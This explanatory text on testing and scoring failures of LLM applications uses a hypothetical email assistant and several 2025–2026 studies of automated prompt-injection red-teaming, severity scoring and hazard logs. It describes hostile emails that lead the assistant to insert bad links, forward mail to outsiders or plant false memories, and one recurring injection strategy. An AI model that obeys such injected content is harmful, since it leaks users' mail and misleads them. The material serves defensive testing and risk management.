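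*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) offers a first guess about where to look for the cause of a failure. It divides an application into three parts: the guardrails, the software that builds prompts and retrieves documents, and the surrounding product. For example, advice outside the product's purpose points mainly to the guardrails, while factual errors point mainly to the prompts and retrieved documents. Testers can then confirm or correct the guess by switching safeguards off.

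The method has limits. A team cannot switch off a model's safety training, so it has to compare models or versions. Replaying the same emails measures protection against only those emails, and an attacker facing a product without a link remover might write different ones. Small changes may also be due to chance, because 6 failures in 200 are consistent with a true rate from 1.1 to 6.4 percent. Ten safeguards have 1,024 possible on-off combinations. Testing with each safeguard off alone, each on alone, all on, and all off takes only 22 setups but can miss interactions among several safeguards.

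### A completed map for the email assistant

The failures and figures in the next table are invented for illustration. Severity means the worst likely result of a single failure. The tests of the model alone used pasted emails for the first two failures and added a simulated forwarding tool for the second. The assistant's permission limit lets it forward mail only within the company.

| Failure | Model alone | Application, mitigations off | Application, mitigations on | Faulty part | Severity | Remaining rate, with 95% confidence interval or limit | Owner |
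|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile email puts a bad link in the summary | 130 of 200 | 124 of 200 | 6 of 200 | Link remover | High | 3.0% of hostile emails (1.1–6.4%) | Interface team |
| Hostile email makes the assistant forward mail to an outsider | 90 of 200 | 84 of 200 | 0 of 200 | Model; the permission limit contains it | Critical | Below 1.5% of hostile emails | Permissions team |
| Hostile email plants a false preference in memory | Not tested: no memory | 22 of 40 | 7 of 40 | Check on new memories | High | 17.5% of test sequences (7.3–32.8%) | Memory team |
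| Summary drops "not" from an ordinary payment email | 5 of 500 | 4 of 500 | 5 of 500 | Model; no safeguard covers it | Medium | 1.0% of such emails (0.3–2.3%) | Summary team |
| Filter hides a genuine message that quotes a threat | Cannot occur | 0 of 300 | 9 of 300 | Mail filter | Medium | 3.0% of such messages (1.4–5.6%) | Filter team |
| Malicious attachment exploits outdated software | Cannot occur | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | File-opening component | Critical | Every attempt until the update | Platform team |

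The platform team should act first because the attachment flaw is severe, the attack works every time, and the repair is known. Ten successes in ten attempts would be weak evidence about a language model's behaviour, but an engineer can explain why this attack works, so a larger sample isn't needed.

The testers could not get the forwarding attack to work with the mitigations on, so it is no longer a residual failure, but it should stay on the map. When tested alone, the model still tried to forward the mail in 45 percent of tests, so the product depends on its permission limit to stop the attack, and a later version might loosen that limit. Zero failures in 200 trials puts an upper bound of 1.5 percent on the failure rate, but only for attacks like those tested.

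The remaining failure rates have different denominators, so the team cannot rank failures by percentage alone. Suppose the assistant reads a million emails a day, of which 100 carry a hidden link instruction and 2,000 are payment emails containing the word "not". Each day it would show about three bad links and omit the "not" about 20 times. However, attackers can send more hostile emails whenever they like, while the number of payment emails depends on ordinary business.

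Each owner needs the authority to change the faulty part. That is hardest for the dropped "not", because another company may have trained the model. The summary team can switch models or display the original sentence beside the summary. Displaying the sentence would help the user notice the mistake but would not prevent it.

### Lists of what to test

If a map shows only the failures a team found, readers cannot tell whether the team tested for other failures or never looked for them. Teams can reduce this problem by working through a published list and marking each entry as failed, tested without failure, untested or irrelevant to the product. They can use Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, including the seven types it added in 2026. Zhou's list has only six categories, but it also covers problems other than attacks, including factual errors, bias and behaviour that worsens after an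 update.

In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) guide their testing with a taxonomy of prompt injections that has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Their automated attacker tries every sub-technique in each scenario, then revises the attempts that fail. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, it found a working injection for more than 90 percent of the techniques, while no other attacker in the comparison exceeded 65 percent.

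A general search can miss a weakness even when it adapts to the target. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60 percent of scenarios, but in only 36 percent when the attacker had to use one particular technique.

Testing every item on such a list still leaves gaps. AutoPI tries one sub-technique per injection, whereas the typical hand-written attack combines three techniques. The taxonomy also covers only how someone constructs an injection, so it leaves out attachments and dropped words.

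MITRE ATLAS has a similar limit, because it catalogues what attackers do. It helps with mapping mainly by giving teams a shared vocabulary, which makes their findings easier to compare. But this works only if teams apply the labels in the same way. Bullwinkel and colleagues filed a user's image jailbreak under "LLM Prompt Injection" but a user's text jailbreak under "LLM Jailbreak".

### Severity scores

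Security teams often rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability (roughly, whether data leaks, whether someone can alter it and whether the service keeps running).

Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, scored threats to language-model systems with both CVSS 3.1 and a rating method from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The two methods often gave different severities. One threat to confidentiality was low under CVSS and high under OWASP. Six threats were critical under OWASP, but none was critical under CVSS. Most of the jailbreak variants received the same severity, so a team could not use the scores to decide which to fix first.

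Moia and colleagues also examined four kinds of deployment using STRIDE, a checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They rated an attack that wastes a system's paid processing as more severe in one deployment than in their general list, because the attacker needed no special privileges there. A severity score copied from a public list may therefore be wrong for a team's own product.

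Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied four scoring systems to 56 attacks on language models and also found that scores varied little from attack to attack. Three language models assigned the scores, people checked the reasoning, and the researchers averaged and rounded the results. Averaging may have removed some real differences, so this is weaker evidence than 56 expert assessments would be.

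Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, reply that CVSS becomes more useful when a team scores whole attack paths. They model a hospital assistant with attack–defence trees, diagrams that start from an attacker's goal, such as leaking health records, and branch into the steps that could lead there. Each step receives the CVSS score for ease of exploitation:

E = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

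The four factors stand for where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to act. The easiest step's score counts if the attacker can choose between steps, and the hardest step's score counts if the attacker needs them all. Nagaraja and Bahsi add the damage only once, at the goal. In their example, a path requires two steps that score 2.8 and 2.1, so it gets the harder step's score of 2.1. Adding 3.6 for the damage gives 5.7 out of 10.

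This approach lets a team see where one defence would block several paths, and compare a path before and after adding it. However, the scores may not reflect how well a defence works. A hostile email that works without any action by the user scores 3.9 for ease of exploitation. Adding a confirmation step lowers that to 2.8 whether users read the request carefully or approve everything, and Microsoft's testers got past human approval very often. Complexity is rated only low or high, so a filter that lets through 3 percent of attacks can get the same credit as one that lets through 0.01 percent.

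One of the method's rules can also make a defence look more effective than it is. In another example, an attacker can get in by either of two easy routes, and a defence makes one of them harder. The method treats the next step of the attack as harder too, even though the other route is still easy. Logs and alerts don't change the score, because Nagaraja and Bahsi deliberately keep the difficulty of an attack separate from the speed of the response. When an attack on a language model has no public record, they use figures from a similar software flaw.

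These difficulties arise because CVSS suits flaws that behave the same way each time. It has no field for recording that a failure occurs in, say, 3 percent of attempts. It also assumes an attacker, so it poorly fits the dropped "not". A stereotyped image arguably does not harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, in which case its CVSS score is zero. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) adds that even the newer CVSS 4.0 does not capture how easily instructions can hijack a component or how components worsen each other's weaknesses.

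OWASP is developing a score for AI agents, called AIVSS, which adds factors such as how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use. Version 0.8 appeared in March 2026. *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* includes a factor for whether a flaw appears inconsistently, since that makes it harder to detect. This factor reflects the unpredictability of agents, but it does not replace a measured failure rate.

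*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) applied the earlier version 0.5 to a protocol that lets agents make payments, and found that eight of 48 threats reached the high band. That version averages the CVSS score with the agent-specific score and then adjusts the result. Averaging can lower the ranking of a serious flaw. In one calculation, a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 got a final score of 6.3, which would be medium on the CVSS scale.

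Another option is to give each finding several scores instead of one. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) has experts score each finding from 1 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. Novelty matters more to researchers than to users, who are harmed just as much by a familiar failure. But it is sensible to score severity and reproducibility separately, and the email assistant's map does the same with separate columns for severity and remaining rate.

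### The same attack thousands of times

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a larger collection of successful attacks produced a weaker defence. Zorz (2026) reported on the study in November 2026 in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. The researchers ran two automated red-teaming tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39 percent and collected 4,282.

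He and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy of the model on each collection, and attacked both copies in three new ways. The strongest attack succeeded on 47.5 percent of 40 test tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's collection and 27.5 percent against the other. They repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method.

| Model and training method | Strongest attack after training on PISmith's attacks | Strongest attack after training on RL-Hammer's attacks |
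|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks. The third, 19 tasks against 11, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if we treat the two sets of results as independent. Zorz also points out that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen model. The study therefore shows that a larger collection of successful attacks does not guarantee a better defence, but it does not show that a larger collection makes the defence worse.

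He and his colleagues think the tools kept rewording a few strategies, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. To find the strategies behind the wording, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection worked, then used a statistical method to reduce the descriptions to a small recurring set. Another language model rated how well those strategies explained a family of attacks that the tools had not seen.

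If the tools had kept finding relevant strategies, the rating should have risen as the collections grew. RL-Hammer's rating levelled off near 0.20 out of 1 on the Qwen model, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two of nine stages. A tool that He and colleagues built to reward new strategies reached about 0.60. These results support their explanation, although the ratings depend on a language model's judgement and on one family of unseen attacks.

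Duplicate findings can distort a map. Suppose a red team has 200 findings, of which 180 are versions of one trick and the other 20 each have a different cause. Fixing the cause of those 180 would remove 90 percent of the findings but only one of the 21 weaknesses. A chart of findings by the team responsible for fixing them would also draw most of the attention to the team that owns the repeated weakness.

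Attack success rates can be a poor measure of how many different vulnerabilities a search finds or a defence removes. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from ASPIRE, a red-teaming system. A search that kept exploiting what worked succeeded 45.5 percent of the time and found 24 unique vulnerabilities, while one that kept exploring succeeded 40.0 percent of the time and found 81. Of the three defences ASPIRE tested, PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate most but removed only 12.5 percent of the unique vulnerabilities, while another defence removed 18.8 percent.

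Merging findings too eagerly can hide separate weaknesses. Two emails with almost identical wording may succeed for different reasons, one because the filter misses the email and the other because the link remover misses its link. A practical rule is to combine findings only if one repair stops them all, and to check by rerunning each one after the repair. The team can then list the weakness once, with a count of its known variants, and keep some of the variants as tests.

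### Accepting a failure and reopening it

When a failure remains, someone has to decide whether the company can release the product anyway. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how industries such as nuclear power make this decision. Engineers first try to remove the hazard. If they can't, they reduce its likelihood or severity. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

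British safety regulation uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner of a risk stop reducing it when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. By that standard, the company could not justify leaving the email assistant's attachment flaw in place, because a cheap update would remove a critical risk. It might accept the dropped "not" once it also displays the original sentence, if no available model makes the mistake less often.

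The engineer who would have to fix a failure should not automatically be the person who accepts its risk. Zhou recommends assigning separate responsibilities to developers, independent testers and subject experts, and deciding in advance which results will block a release. That decision should account for uncertainty. If the company will tolerate bad links from at most 5 percent of hostile emails, 6 failures in 200 are not enough to establish that the assistant meets the limit, because the true rate could be as high as 6.4 percent. Fifteen failures in 500 are also a 3 percent rate, but the upper limit is about 4.9 percent, so the assistant would pass. The company also has options besides release or delay, and OWASP intends its scores to inform decisions to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it.

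Safety engineers keep a hazard log, a running record of hazards and the actions meant to control them. For the email assistant, each accepted failure would need an entry with the versions of the model and system prompt, the enabled tools, the measured rate, the reason for accepting it, the risk owner's name and a review date. Feakins and colleagues warn against "paper safety", in which a company uses such documents merely to approve a decision it has already made. They want the record to begin during development and continue until the system is retired.

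Zhou recommends rerunning the regression set whenever the company changes the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval method or a large part of the document collection. The tests should check for particular failures, since the wording of a correct answer may change from run to run. The team should add new red-team findings to the set. Given the PIPETTE results, it should choose a few tests for each known weakness rather than thousands of versions of one injection.

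A change to the product can reopen an entry even when the failure rate stays the same. Suppose the company accepted the false preferences in memory because the assistant could forward mail only to colleagues. If a later version can forward mail to anyone, a false preference could send invoices to a stranger, and the risk owner has to decide again whether to accept the 17.5 percent rate.
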